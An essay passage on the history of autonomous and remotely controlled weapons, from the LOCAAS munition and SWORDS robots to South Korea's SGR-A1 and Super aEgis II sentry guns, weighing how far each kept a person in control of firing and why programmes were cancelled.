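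The air force tested the link at Eglin on 21 October 2005. According to SpaceWar's *Lockheed Martin Successfully Flight Tests Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System* (2005), LOCAAS flew more than 40 nautical miles in about 15 minutes, searched an area as planned and reported the vehicles it identified. An air force operator then used a laptop to send it to a moving vehicle elsewhere on the range. The operator could also order it to break off an attack or abandon the mission. The test included three more munitions, which were simulated by computer.

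The link allowed two kinds of control. LOCAAS was semi-autonomous when the operator sent it to a particular vehicle, and a supervised autonomous weapon when it searched by itself and the operator could only break off the attack. Breaking off an attack would have been hard, because a munition flying at 100 metres a second takes only 10 seconds to reach a vehicle it recognises one kilometre ahead. In that time, its report has to travel through a satellite, the operator has to judge it, and the order has to travel back.

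The published description of the test mentions reports of each vehicle's identity, position and time, but no pictures the operator could have used to check them. The operator also had a network that combined data from other sensors, but the network and its sensors were simulated in this test. The flight therefore proved that a person could redirect the munition, but not that a person could catch its mistakes.

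*Powered low cost autonomous attack system* (Savage, O'Neal and Brown, 2006) reports three successful free flights before work on the link began, and SpaceWar reports five successful flights in all, one with a live warhead. Five flights are far too few to measure a rare error. If each had searched 50 square kilometres without a false report, the total would be 250 square kilometres. By a common statistical rule, the true error rate could still be as high as three divided by the area searched, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 3 ÷ 250 = 0.012 per square kilometre, or 0.6 false reports per 50-square-kilometre mission. The laboratory also flew the seeker underneath aircraft in four series of tests, which must have covered much more ground, but the error rates are not public.

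### Why LOCAAS never entered service

Work attributes the decision not to field LOCAAS to fear of unintended engagements, which was greatest for large search areas and long missions. He thinks a data link could have solved the problem, but at a price. His explanation is consistent with the fact that a weapon searching a larger area has more chances to mistake something for a target, and with reports that LOCAAS had no future without an operator in the loop.

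The evidence for the decision itself is weak. Work, writing in 2021, about fifteen years after the last tests, names neither the leaders nor the date. He was not one of the Pentagon's leaders when LOCAAS was flying, but he became deputy secretary of defense in 2014, so he may have heard the reason from people who were involved. He illustrates the leaders' concern with a rule from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which cannot have guided an earlier decision. He also treats the data link as a remedy that the Pentagon did not adopt, without mentioning that the air force had already flown LOCAAS with one.

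The reasons from 1997, immature technology and the army's refusal to pay, are much better documented. The laboratory wrote them down within about a year, and it had no motive to invent criticism of its own project. But they explain only why LOCAAS missed one demonstration. Within months the air force had found another way to pay for it, and six years later the seeker was finding targets in free flight. The slides therefore do not show that these reasons led to a decision not to buy the munition after 2005.

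The two explanations are also more alike than they seem. A general who thinks that recognition software is immature fears that it will miss targets or attack the wrong ones, so the doubts of 1997 may have been an early form of the fear that Work describes. Only the army's refusal to pay is clearly separate from that fear.

Cost may also have influenced the final decision. The air force hoped to pay no more than $33,000 each for 12,000 munitions, about $396 million in total, and a satellite link would have raised the price. LOCAAS also had to compete with a new small bomb. FAS reports that in January 1998 the air force planned to combine the two in a single programme. LOCAAS did not enter service, but the bomb did in 2006, in a version for fixed targets whose coordinates the crew enters.

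Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)* records that the programme was cancelled, but its summary gives neither a date nor a reason. Work's account is therefore the only direct explanation of the cancellation. It is believable, but would be more convincing if a memorandum or a named official supported it. The LOCAAS case is fair evidence that the Pentagon worried about attacking the wrong target, and weaker evidence that the programme was cancelled for this reason alone.

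### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon

The air force had fewer doubts about the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the submunition inside the CBU-105 bomb. It deployed the bomb in 1999 and used it in Iraq in 2003. Each submunition uses a laser and a heat sensor to find a vehicle.

One bomb can attack an area of 1,500 by 500 feet, or about 0.07 square kilometres, according to Work. He gives a slightly smaller area, 15 acres, for a release from higher up, so both numbers must be rough. The smallest search area the laboratory wanted for LOCAAS was about 700 times as large. At a rate of one false report per 500 square kilometres, a single sweep of the bomb's area would produce a mistake about once in 7,000 attacks. If each of the 40 submunitions made its own independent sweep, there would be a mistake about once in 180 attacks, compared with once in ten missions for LOCAAS. The bomb's simpler sensors probably made more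 mistakes per square kilometre than this, but their error rate would have had to be many times higher for an attack to produce as many mistakes as a LOCAAS mission.

Because the submunitions cover only a small area and cannot follow a target, a column of tanks that drives away before the bomb arrives will probably escape, and the submunitions may hit nothing. LOCAAS would have kept searching, covering another 4 square kilometres every minute of ground that nobody had checked.

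The aircraft's crew, or whoever gave them the target, could find out what was in such a small area shortly before the attack. This supports the Pentagon's view that a person who picks the group has picked the target, as long as the group is purely military. If a civilian bus is caught between two tanks, a submunition may well hit it, because the bus is also warm. The bomb's safety depends on a person knowing what is in a small area, much as the CAPTOR mine's depended on the deep sea being empty.

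### The loitering missile of NLOS-LS

The army tried a searching missile again in the 2000s with the Non-Line-of-Sight Launch System, or NLOS-LS, a box of missiles that soldiers could leave on the ground or on a lorry and fire from a distance. It planned two types: the Precision Attack Missile, which would fly to a target that somebody had already located, and the Loitering Attack Missile, which would circle over an area and search it with a laser seeker related to the one in LOCAAS.

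Soldiers would choose the loitering missile's area and types of target, and the missile would find and identify individual vehicles. The design included a radio link from the start so an opercould receive what the missile had found and redirect the missile. The army had thus accepted the extra cost of a link, which Work names as an obstacle for LOCAAS.

The loitering missile fell behind the simpler Precision Attack Missile, and the army kept the first in research while preparing the second for production. Fein wrote in *Defense Daily* that Raytheon, which made the Precision Attack Missile, had completed five successful guided flights, four flights with the seeker aboard an aircraft, and more than 120 runs against small boats. But when soldiers tried the missile in early 2010, it missed most of its targets. The army cancelled the launch system that year, citing the cost as well, and the navy,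 which had wanted the missile for small warships, dropped it in 2011.

The loitering missile lost its launcher because of the Precision Attack Missile's failures and price, so nobody had to decide whether the loitering missile could be trusted to find its own targets. The Precision Attack Missile failed in a 2010 trial with ordinary soldiers, which suggests some caution about LOCAAS. The developers of LOCAAS ran all of its successful flights, and it never faced a trial of that kind.

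## American armed ground robots and unmanned combat aircraft, 2003 to 2016

The NLOS-LS missile launcher was part of Future Combat Systems, an army programme that began development in 2003 and was also meant to produce armed robots. Those robots were still years away when some soldiers in Iraq asked for a gun on Talon, the small tracked robot they already used against roadside bombs. Army engineers and Talon's maker, Foster-Miller, built the armed version, called SWORDS, and the army sent three of them to Iraq in the summer of 2007.

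### How SWORDS fired

SWORDS stood about three feet high and carried a machine gun and four cameras. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* (January 2005), the conversion took six months and about $2 million, and each armed robot cost $200,000. A soldier up to half a mile away drove the robot with joysticks, watched its video and pressed a button to fire if he identified a target. The robot did not search for, track or choose between targets, so by the usual definitions it was a remote-controlled gun, not an automated weapon.

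This was stricter human control than on the LOCAAS munition, whose operator could at best redirect it or call it off. But the robot's operator had to judge the target from video. Shay, an army officer at the Naval War College, argued in *Pandora's Box* (2010) that this would lead to more mistakes about who was a combatant. A camera gives a narrower and coarser view than the eye, and the operator also has to watch for danger around himself. In a town, concrete and steel weaken the radio signal so much that he has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, which removes most of the half-mile safety distance.

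On the other hand, a soldier who is not under fire can wait and look again before shooting. SWORDS never fired at an enemy, so its record does not show which effect is larger.

### The reports of uncommanded movement

The army had planned to send 18 robots to Iraq in the spring of 2005. Gilmore (2006) reported in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* that it was still testing them in January 2006. The army sent only three, more than two years late.

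In April 2008 someone at a robotics conference asked Kevin Fahey, the army official responsible for ground combat systems, what had happened to the army's armed robots in Iraq. Fahey answered that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". *Popular Mechanics* wrote that the army had pulled the robots off the battlefield. Other outlets made stronger claims, and The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) described a thwarted rebellion.

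*Popular Mechanics* then issued a clarification, which the blog opswarfare (2008) printed beside the original paragraph in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"*. The blog found the original misleading. Fahey had given no dates, so the movement could have happened before the robots went to Iraq. He had also said that a really bad accident could delay armed robots by 10 or 20 years. The magazine explained that he meant this as a reason for caution, not to describe something SWORDS had done.

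Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe* reports that Foster-Miller acknowledged three uncommanded movements. A loose wire caused one, a broken solder joint caused another, and in the third a motor burned out and the robot slid backwards down a hill. The company said that all three happened before the robot received its safety certification, and that it had since doubled the soldering and added backup circuits. Foster-Miller had an interest in giving this account, but Fahey confirmed by email that SWORDS was still in Iraq.

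Accounts differ on which part of the robot moved. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, Magnuson reported Fahey as saying that the turret had turned without a command, although the gun had never fired by itself. About a decade later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson wrote that the chassis had moved during a demonstration for army leaders shortly before the robots left for Iraq. Either fault could be dangerous, because the firing button protects bystanders only if the gun stays pointed where the operator aimed it. The Sergeant York's crews had a similar problem when its computer changed targets during a burst.

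### Why the army kept SWORDS behind sandbags

Senior army leaders were not willing to send SWORDS on combat missions. In Iraq, the local commander ordered his troops to use the three robots as fixed guns, and the troops weighed down the chassis with sandbags. Robert Quinn of Foster-Miller asked why the army did not put the gun on a tripod instead. According to an army statement quoted by Shay, soldiers also used the robots for surveillance and guard duty, technical issues remained, and SWORDS had no funding at the time.

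The army had approved the purchase of 80 more armed robots under an urgent request from the field, but its acquisition office never asked for the money. According to Quinn, the army had no agreed tactics for the robots and could not develop any until it had enough to train with. Fahey blamed the urgent request, which had produced a robot quickly but without thorough engineering.

Magnuson treats SWORDS as an early example of how a lack of trust between people and robots can end a technology. Fahey's remark that "everybody lost confidence in it" supports this. But SWORDS made no decisions about targets, and a loose wire would make users distrust any remote-controlled machine. SWORDS is therefore good evidence that unreliable equipment can end a programme, but a poor guide to how the army would have received a reliable robot with more autonomy.

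### The armed robots of Future Combat Systems

Future Combat Systems was to replace most of the army's combat vehicles with lighter ones, some of them uncrewed, and connect them all through a network. The plan included a heavy armed robot and a lighter one, the Armed Robotic Vehicle Assault (Light), which was to carry a machine gun and two anti-tank missiles. The lighter robot shared its chassis with two unarmed vehicles, one for transport and one for clearing mines, in a family called MULE.

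Most of the planned autonomy was for driving. A separate package of sensors and software, the Autonomous Navigation System, was to let the vehicles follow a road, avoid obstacles and trail behind a soldier or another vehicle. The armed version would also have software to help its operator find and recognise targets. Jim Lowrie, whose company developed robotics for the military, told the Los Angeles Times that for the foreseeable future a person would decide who was friend or foe, because this was hard to automate.

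The army deferred the heavy robot in 2007. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, proposed cancelling the crewed vehicles of Future Combat Systems, and in June the Pentagon ended it as a single programme. Gates objected that the vehicle designs relied on better information to make up for thinner armour. In Iraq and Afghanistan, enemies often attacked at close range, where a network gave little warning.

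Congress's auditors had been documenting other problems for years. Francis (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told a Senate subcommittee that the programme could not be carried out with the time, money and technology available. Only 40 per cent of its critical technologies were close to maturity when development began. The crewed vehicles grew from 19 tons to 29 tons, which made them too heavy for the transport aircraft meant to carry them. By 2009 the army had spent about 60 per cent of the programme's development money but reached only a preliminary design.

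Sullivan (2010), in *Defense Acquisitions*, gave the House of Representatives the costs, in 2009 dollars:

| | 2003 estimate | 2009 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $89.8 billion | $159.3 billion |
| Cost for each of 15 brigades | $6.0 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Lines of software code | 34 million | more than 114 million |
| Time from start of development to first use | 7.5 years | 12.25 years |

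The figures for each brigade are the total divided by 15. The army had spent about $18 billion by 2009. Its generals disputed the auditors' findings in March of that year. Lieutenant General Ross Thompson said he did not know how the auditors had arrived at a $21 billion cost increase, according to DefenceTalk's *GAO Report Mischaracterizes Army Efforts on FCS* (2009). But the estimates in the table are based on the Pentagon's own data and show a larger increase.

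### The armed robot that outlasted the programme

The light armed robot was one of the last Future Combat Systems vehicles the army cancelled, which suggests that it did not end the programme because it distrusted armed robots. In a January 2010 letter, which Malenic reported in *Defense Daily*, the army told Congress that it was terminating the two unarmed MULE vehicles, which no longer met its needs, and would continue with the armed one. A spokesman for Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said in *Lockheed MULE Still Kicking* (2010) that the armed version made up about 90 per cent of planned MULE production.

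Later that year the army replaced the armed robot with a plan for a Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, which soldiers could fit with weapons, sensors or equipment against roadside bombs. A Pentagon memorandum cancelled this plan too on 29 July 2011, after a review of the army's equipment plans (Bertuca, 2011, *Army Review Leads To Cancellation Of MM-UGV, Related Systems*). The vehicle's weight had risen from a planned 2.5 tons in 2005 to 3.5 tons. *Army decides MULE no longer meets its needs* (Defense One, 2011) reported that the army told Congress it was too heavy. Soldiers on foot now wanted a vehicle that could go with them on helicopter assaults.

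GAO's *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012) gives the fullest account of the decision. The army never got a formal requirement for the vehicle approved, partly because its users' priorities kept changing. Cancelling the vehicle freed about $2.5 billion in planned spending for 2013 to 2017. The navigation system was further along, with about 90 per cent of its hardware and 75 per cent of its software complete. Its maker offered to finish the work already under way for $35 million, and the army declined. That sum is small beside $2.5 billion, so the army probably declined mainly because it no longer had a vehicle to put the system in.

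A team of robotics experts had advised the army that the system's basic navigation was no better than that of six alternatives, including Google's driverless car. The comparison took ten days and involved no field tests. The experts recognised that the army's system could drive across country, while the commercial ones had run almost entirely on paved roads. Their advice was therefore weak evidence about the quality of the technology, but a reasonable basis for deciding whether to keep paying for it without an approved use.

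The unfinished software included functions for driving at higher speeds and following a soldier safely, so soldiers had some reason to distrust a 3.5-ton vehicle driving behind them. GAO also noted that nobody had independently tested the system. But these doubts were about driving, and the auditors recorded no objection to how the armed version would select targets or fire.

### The Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme

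The Pentagon combined air force and navy projects for unmanned jets that could attack defended targets. The resulting Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems programme began in 2003 under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Boeing's two X-45A test aircraft did much of the early flying.

The X-45As followed their routes automatically, without a pilot steering them from the ground. In a test in February 2005, two of them were on patrol when they were alerted to a simulated air-defence site. Their computers compared the aircraft's positions, fuel and simulated weapons to choose which one should attack. An operator on the ground then had to authorise the strike.

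The joint programme ended a year later. The Quadrennial Defense Review of February 2006, the Pentagon's regular statement of its strategy, called for a new land-based long-range bomber and a separate unmanned aircraft for the navy's carriers. A carrier aircraft has to be small enough for the deck and strong enough for catapult launches and abrupt landings, and the air force had no reason to accept those limits in a bomber.

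The review did not cite objections to automatic flight as a reason, and the navy carried on with Northrop Grumman's design from the same programme. The air force's choice is more debatable. Pilots led the service, which went on to develop a crewed bomber, so a preference for pilots may have played some part. But the air force was also buying more armed Predator and Reaper drones at the time, so it evidently did not object to unmanned aircraft that killed people, as long as a person released the weapon.

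### The X-47B and the change to a tanker

The navy's X-47B demonstrator was meant to show whether an unmanned jet could operate from a carrier. It had weapons bays, but the navy never armed it, so its trials did not test any arrangement for approving an attack.

In May 2013 an X-47B took off from the carrier USS George H.W. Bush. On 10 July it landed on the ship twice. Its computers controlled the approach and corrected for the movement of the deck, while an operator supervised and could send it instructions. On another approach that day the aircraft detected a fault in one of its navigation computers, broke off and flew to an airfield. In April 2015 an X-47B refuelled from a tanker in flight under automatic control.

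The navy planned to follow it with UCLASS, an operational aircraft for surveillance and strike. The navy favoured long surveillance patrols with a limited ability to attack, but Senator John McCain and other members of Congress wanted a more dangerous aircraft, a stealthy one that could bomb heavily defended targets far from the carrier.

In its February 2016 budget request, the Pentagon turned the project into a refuelling aircraft, later named the MQ-25. Navy fighters were using roughly 20 to 30 per cent of their flights to refuel other fighters. At a share of 25 per cent, giving that work to a drone would raise the number of combat missions in every 100 fighter flights from 75 to 100, an increase of a third. A tanker also needed less stealth than a bomber and was expected to be cheaper and ready sooner.

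The navy still expected the tanker to take off from and land on a crowded deck without a pilot, so it probably trusted automatic flight. The documented reasons for giving up the weapons were the shortage of fighters, the cost and the long dispute over the mission, though some officers may have been relieved by the decision.

### Could distrust have worked indirectly?

The lack of a requirement for an armed ground robot supports a better argument that distrust was important. Programmes need commanders to request them, and commanders are unlikely to request a weapon they would be afraid to use. If so, distrust could end a programme without appearing in any audit, because the documents would record only that nobody had established a need.

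The evidence for this is mixed. GAO found that commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan did submit urgent requests for unmanned ground vehicles, mainly to deal with roadside bombs. Bombs caused the most battlefield casualties, followed by gunshots, so the commanders may have asked for help with the larger danger. Even those requests failed to get priority, partly because the bomb-detecting sensors were immature. An unarmed robot could therefore face the same problems as an armed one.

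The Marine Corps paid for a successor to SWORDS called MAARS. At a demonstration in Georgia in 2010, MAARS advanced into a mock village and fired its weapons successfully. But Magnuson found that, about a decade after SWORDS went to Iraq, neither the army nor the marines had an armed ground robot in service or an established programme to buy one.

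## South Korean sentry guns, 2003 to 2026

In June 2010 the South Korean army installed a robot with a machine gun at a guard post in the Demilitarized Zone, the four-kilometre-wide strip that has separated the two Koreas since 1953. The robot, the SGR-A1, stayed in one place, so it had none of the driving problems of the American ground robots. The army planned to put more of them along the whole border if the trial went well. By 2016 most of the border had cameras and alarm fences, and soldiers watched the screens.

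### Why South Korea wanted robot sentries

The demilitarised zone between the two Koreas is about 250 kilometres long, and Seoul is only about 56 kilometres south of it. North Korea's army is roughly twice the size of the South's. South Korea guards the zone largely with conscripts, some of them in guard posts inside it and many more in "general outposts" along the fence on its southern edge.

Most of these soldiers spend their nights watching ground where nothing happens. Stilwell, in *These insane robot machine guns guard the Korean DMZ*, reports that Huh Kwang-hak, a spokesman for the manufacturer Samsung Techwin, argued that human soldiers fall asleep or lose concentration and robots do not. Huh was promoting his company's product, but the army had similar worries. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *An Exploratory Study on the Success Factors of the GOP Scientific Guard*, write that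 a South Korean civilian crossed to the North in 2004 and a North Korean soldier came south in 2005. Both incidents embarrassed the army and led it to look for technical help.

South Korea was also going to have fewer conscripts. The average number of children per woman fell from 4.53 in 1970 to about 1.2 in 2003 and 0.78 in 2022. *A Development Direction for Scientific Guard Systems* (Kwon, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) cites a forecast of about 150,000 available recruits in 2040, roughly 60 per cent of the number for 2025.

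The government began paying for a robot sentry in 2003. Four institutions, led by Samsung Techwin and Korea University, worked on it and had prototypes by 2006. That November, Shin Hyun-don, a defence ministry official, said the aim was to hand soldiers' guard and observation duties to robots. Crane's *Samsung Developing Armed Sentry Robot for Security Missions* gives a planned price of about $200,000 and a planned date of late 2007. The robot reached the border two and a half years later than planned, at 400 million won, or about $330,000.

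### From detection to firing

The SGR-A1 searched with low-light and thermal cameras. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) describes software that could distinguish people from animals and other objects. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), the SGR-A1 could spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile away at night, and its machine gun had a range of 800 metres. A person spotted a mile away at night would therefore have to walk across open ground for about nine minutes to come within range.

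Samsung Techwin's *Intelligent Surveillance & Security Systems*, a brochure for the later export models, describes what happened next. One set of cameras went on searching while a second tracked the intruder. The system could pick the most important target by itself, or an operator could choose one. A cable or radio link carried the pictures to a control centre, where the operator could talk to the intruder through a loudspeaker and send soldiers to the spot.

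The gun was an optional extra. Samsung presented it as a way for the operator to "provide suppression" until soldiers arrived. The operator could also use a spotlight or a very loud alarm. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* mentions rubber bullets as an alternative to live rounds.

The brochure covers detection, tracking and firing in some detail but has little on how the system identified intruders. According to Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot*, the border version classed anyone in the zone as an enemy by default, then asked for an access code, which it checked by voice recognition. A South Korean patrol would know the code, but a North Korean defector or a lost farmer would not, so the code could not distinguish civilians from enemies.

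Velez-Green writes that the system could also recognise a surrender, such as when someone dropped a weapon and raised both hands. East Germany's SM-70 mines had no such check and went off when anything moved their wires. But people who want to surrender do not always show it at once. A defector, for example, may crawl or hide because he is afraid of both armies.

Velez-Green thinks it was safe to assume that every intruder was an enemy, because the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it and most refugees leave North Korea through China. The record of crossings suggests otherwise. Kwon and colleagues count 17 defections to the South across the land border between 2012 and early 2023, two crossings to the North, and no infiltration by enemy forces. If those figures are right, a gun that relied on this assumption would have been wrong about every crossing in that period.

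### Could the gun fire by itself?

The claim that the SGR-A1 had an automatic firing mode dates from 2007, when Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team, told an engineering magazine that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to mean that the robot was able to decide. That one word is weak evidence, because Yoo may have been stating a rule that his team had built into the machine, and he was probably not speaking in his first language.

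Samsung issued its first denial the same year, telling *Popular Science* that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button.

In 2008 researchers at California Polytechnic State University wrote in a report for the US Navy's research office that either a soldier or the robot itself could fire the gun. This is the most direct statement that an automatic mode existed. The BBC, NBC, *The Atlantic* and other outlets later reported the same. Velez-Green counts these reports as further confirmation, but most of the journalists had probably not seen the gun and may have relied on the same few earlier accounts.

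In July 2010, after the trial had begun, a defence ministry spokesman confirmed that the army was testing sentry robots that combined surveillance, tracking, firing and voice recognition, according to Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010). He declined to give details, so he neither confirmed nor denied an automatic mode. Huh, the Samsung spokesman, said that year that the robots could watch automatically but "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures".

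Later in 2010 the United States granted Samsung Techwin a patent for an "automatic shooting mechanism and robot", according to The Firearm Blog. The patent shows that the company's engineers had worked on the idea, but not that the company built it, and the blog does not connect the mechanism to the gun on the border.

Outside observers continued to disagree. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and had little reason to play down the danger, wrote that the SGR-A1 could fire "if a human grants the command". Velez-Green concluded in 2015 that reliable reports pointed to an automatic mode with a human veto, although he conceded that outsiders could not be sure. He added that neither Samsung nor the government could have admitted to such a mode, because of the bad publicity. That is a good reason to give their denials less weight, but it does not make it more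 likely that the mode existed.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what the equipment could do with what the army allowed. Operators could fire the gun from a control room, so it must have had an electric trigger, and the computer was already aiming it. If Samsung's key physically closed the firing circuit, the computer could not have fired the gun without it. But if the key only signalled a person's approval to the computer, different software could have removed the need for it. Even a key in the circuit would be little protection if an officer ordered the operators to leave it turned.

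The evidence is more consistent on who gave the order to fire. The trade website Army Technology reported in 2010 that an operator could order the gun to fire if he failed to identify the intruder over the audio or video link. Engadget also reported that people would control the weapons while the robots kept watch. The SGR-A1 on trial therefore seems to have needed human approval for each engagement. It is still unclear whether the army could have removed that requirement by changing a setting.

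### The case for letting it fire

Velez-Green would have preferred a gun that fires unless its operator vetoes the shot. He argues that an operator in charge of several guns could not approve every shot if attackers came in waves or at many points at once, and that even a short wait for approval might let a sniper escape. He also thinks a faster defence would deter North Korea from attacking.

Velez-Green's argument is reasonable for an invasion, but it does not justify letting a sentry gun fire without approval on an ordinary night, when the most likely intruder is an animal and the next most likely is a defector. Air-defence crews face a similar problem when too many missiles are coming, and they switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. They can leave that mode off until such a raid begins, and a border army could do the same.

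He admits that a veto would probably come too late for the first person the gun shot by mistake, and would only stop it from shooting more people.

### What became of the SGR-A1

The army installed the trial unit at a guard post in the central part of the zone. An official told *Army Technology* that the army would deploy the robots at guard posts along the whole border if the tests succeeded by the end of 2010. Officials refused to tell *Stars and Stripes* how many robots the army had installed or where.

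Later accounts of its success come mainly from Samsung. SecurityInformed repeats the company's claim that it had "successfully deployed" SGR robots in the Demilitarized Zone and in the Panama Canal Zone. The claim covers a family of products, some of which were only cameras, and a trial at one guard post could count as a deployment. Velez-Green mentions reports that several units were operational in 2015 but gives no number or location.

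Kim and colleagues, some of whom worked for the South Korean joint chiefs of staff and the military academy, do not mention the SGR-A1 in their history of how the army automated the fence. Kwon and colleagues, most of them army officers, write that the army should have remote-controlled weapons on the main approaches by 2035. They are unlikely to have written this if the army had already lined the border with sentry guns. The wider deployment planned in 2010 therefore almost certainly did not happen, although neither paper reports a trial result, a decision to cancel the deployment or a reason it did not go ahead.

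*Trends and Acquisition Strategies on Defense Unmanned Robot Core Technology*, a 2014 Korean article on military robots in general, gives reasons that may apply here. It says that planners treated robots as a long-term option because the forces had not decided how to use them and Korean robot technology was not mature enough. Government spending on military robots had also fallen, from 42.9 billion won in 2011 to 12.6 billion in 2013. American armed robots had faced much the same problem, since no commander had a formal plan for using them.

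### Alarm fences watched by soldiers

Kim and colleagues date the army's decision to build the alarm fence to October 2005, before the SGR-A1 prototypes were ready. The decision was therefore not a response to a failure of the gun, and the army pursued both projects for several years.

The fence system has cameras to detect people approaching, optical fibres or other sensors on the wire to detect somebody cutting or climbing it, and a control room that receives the pictures and alarms. If an alarm looks real, the soldiers in the control room send a patrol. The system has no weapon, so a soldier at the scene decides whether to shoot, as at the signal fence that East Germany built when it removed its mines.

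The army had planned to install the fence along the whole border between 2007 and 2011 for about 100 billion won. But testers judged the pilot project of 2006 and 2007 unfit for combat use, and in 2012 they judged the first main project unfit too. The army finally installed the fence in 2015 and 2016.

Yang says in *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* that the army responded to the failed tests by considerably relaxing its requirements, because commanders counted the installation as an achievement. The sensors could only place an intruder within a stretch of 30 to 50 metres, compared with a few metres at civilian airports.

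Yang reports 2,749 faults between September 2015 and August 2020, or about 1.5 a day. The joint chiefs of staff studied the system from February to June 2020 and found that a false alarm sounded at each company's outpost every four and a half minutes on average, often because of wind or a bird. That is 320 a day at each outpost, or nearly 117,000 a year. Kwon and colleagues counted fewer than two people a year crossing the entire land border.

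The army gave parliament a much lower figure of 12,190 false alarms and alarm errors from 2017 to June 2022, about six a day for the whole front. The two counts must cover different things. The army's list probably includes only alarms that somebody reported as a technical fault, and leaves out those set off by birds. The joint chiefs' figure may be too high, since Yang writes that they carried out the study to justify buying a new system, but it is closer to the number of alarms that soldiers in the control room heard.

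Kwon and colleagues write that some of those soldiers turned the alarms down on purpose and others stopped noticing them. In November 2020 a North Korean climbed the fence on the eastern front, and the system did not work properly. On 1 January 2022 the same man climbed back over in the same area. The alarm sounded this time, but the soldiers who checked found nothing wrong.

A person in the control room was therefore not enough to make the system reliable. But the false alarms are also a strong argument against automatic fire. If the army had connected a gun to this fence with no person in between, alarms could have triggered it 320 times a day at every outpost.

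The fence also freed fewer soldiers from guard duty than the government had hoped. In an earlier survey, commanders and staff officers rated it effective, especially at saving manpower, but Kim and colleagues doubt the result because the survey did not define its terms clearly. Kwon and colleagues found that it saved almost no manpower. Soldiers who had stood in sentry boxes with rifles now watched monitors, and others had to repair the equipment or wait to answer alarms. Repairs could take months. Yang reports in *15.9km of Frontline Science-based Surveillance Network Not Restored* that in November 2020 the army had still not restored 15.9 kilometres of the system that heavy rain had damaged in August.

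### The Super aEgis II

In 2010 DoDAAM, a smaller South Korean company, introduced a heavier sentry gun, the Super aEgis II. It carried a 12.7-millimetre machine gun and could detect a person about three kilometres away by day. DoDAAM was much more open than Samsung about automatic fire. When the gun appeared, New Atlas' *DoDAMM's Super aEgis 2* described a fully autonomous mode and a manual one.

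In 2015 Jungsuk Park, an engineer at the company, told the BBC that the original version could fire automatically, but that all the customers then asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. Park said adding them was not technically difficult. His account is believable because it matches the descriptions from 2010 and because the company gained little by admitting that its first design had worried buyers.

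With the safeguards, an operator had to enter a password to unlock the gun's ability to fire, then give a separate manual command before it would shoot. The password kept out unauthorised users but did not concern any particular target, so only the manual command could count as approval for an engagement.

The two steps could also divide authority between two people. If only an officer knew the password, he could decide when the gun could be used and leave individual shots to the operator. American weapons control orders similarly let a commander set limits without approving every shot. If the operator knew the password, one tired soldier could carry out both steps, and the second step would add little protection against his mistakes. It is unclear from the company's account which arrangement its customers used.

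A buyer could probably have the safeguards removed. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, writes that DoDAAM could modify most of the safety features at a customer's request, so that the software would fire after detecting someone. This is plausible because the gun originally fired without the safeguards, which the company added later. An outside observer could not tell which settings a gun's owner had chosen. DoDAAM told the BBC that it had sold more than 30 of the guns, many of them to guard air bases and other sites in the Middle East.

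The customers' request is good evidence that armies may have their own reasons to want human approval before a gun fires. Shooting its own patrol or a member of the palace staff is a serious problem for a guard force, even if no law forbids automatic fire. But because the customers had asked for the protection, it lasted only as long as they wanted it.

StrategyPage also claims that the South Korean army had bought most of the guns for the Demilitarized Zone, and that one failed to fire in May 2020. That month, North Korean soldiers hit a South Korean guard post with four bullets. The South Koreans tried to return fire with a remote-controlled heavy machine gun, but it did not work, so they fired other guns. The South Korean military blamed the failure on a broken firing pin.

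The incident shows that by 2020 at least some guard posts had guns that a soldier could fire remotely. It is weaker evidence that the gun was a Super aEgis II, because StrategyPage gives no source for that claim and dates the weapon's introduction to 2015, five years too late. Whichever gun it was, a person had given the order to fire.

### The boycott of KAIST

In 2015 Samsung sold Samsung Techwin, the maker of the SGR-A1, to Hanwha, a large arms company. In February 2018 another Hanwha company opened a research centre for artificial intelligence and defence with KAIST, one of South Korea's leading science universities. *The Korea Times* reported that the partners were joining an international race to develop autonomous weapons.

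On 4 April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST, organised by Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Australia. They would not visit KAIST, receive its visitors or work with it on research until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They wrote that they had already asked for such a promise without success.

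KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost at once that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons and would not do research that went against human dignity, including work on weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST described the centre's work as command and decision software, navigation for large unmanned submarines, pilot training, and object recognition and tracking. Walsh and the others called off the boycott on 9 April, the day a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons opened in Geneva.

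The researchers got the promise they had demanded in less than a week. KAIST gave up little by making it, and they had not asked it to close the centre or end its partnership with Hanwha. The promise was also loose. Software that recognises and tracks objects could help a camera operator on the border or aim a gun. "Meaningful human control" had no agreed definition, so KAIST could keep its promise while working on a weapon that needed an operator's approval to fire.

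The boycott probably did not change what South Korea put on its border, because the army had chosen cameras and unarmed fences years before. It may have made Korean universities and companies more careful about how they described their military work.

### Policy and border automation up to 2026

South Korea's stated policy favours human control but does not specify what form it should take. In 2015 its diplomats told a United Nations meeting that they were wary of fully autonomous weapons that removed meaningful human control, because such weapons might malfunction and it might be unclear who was responsible. They also said the talks should not hold back civilian robotics.

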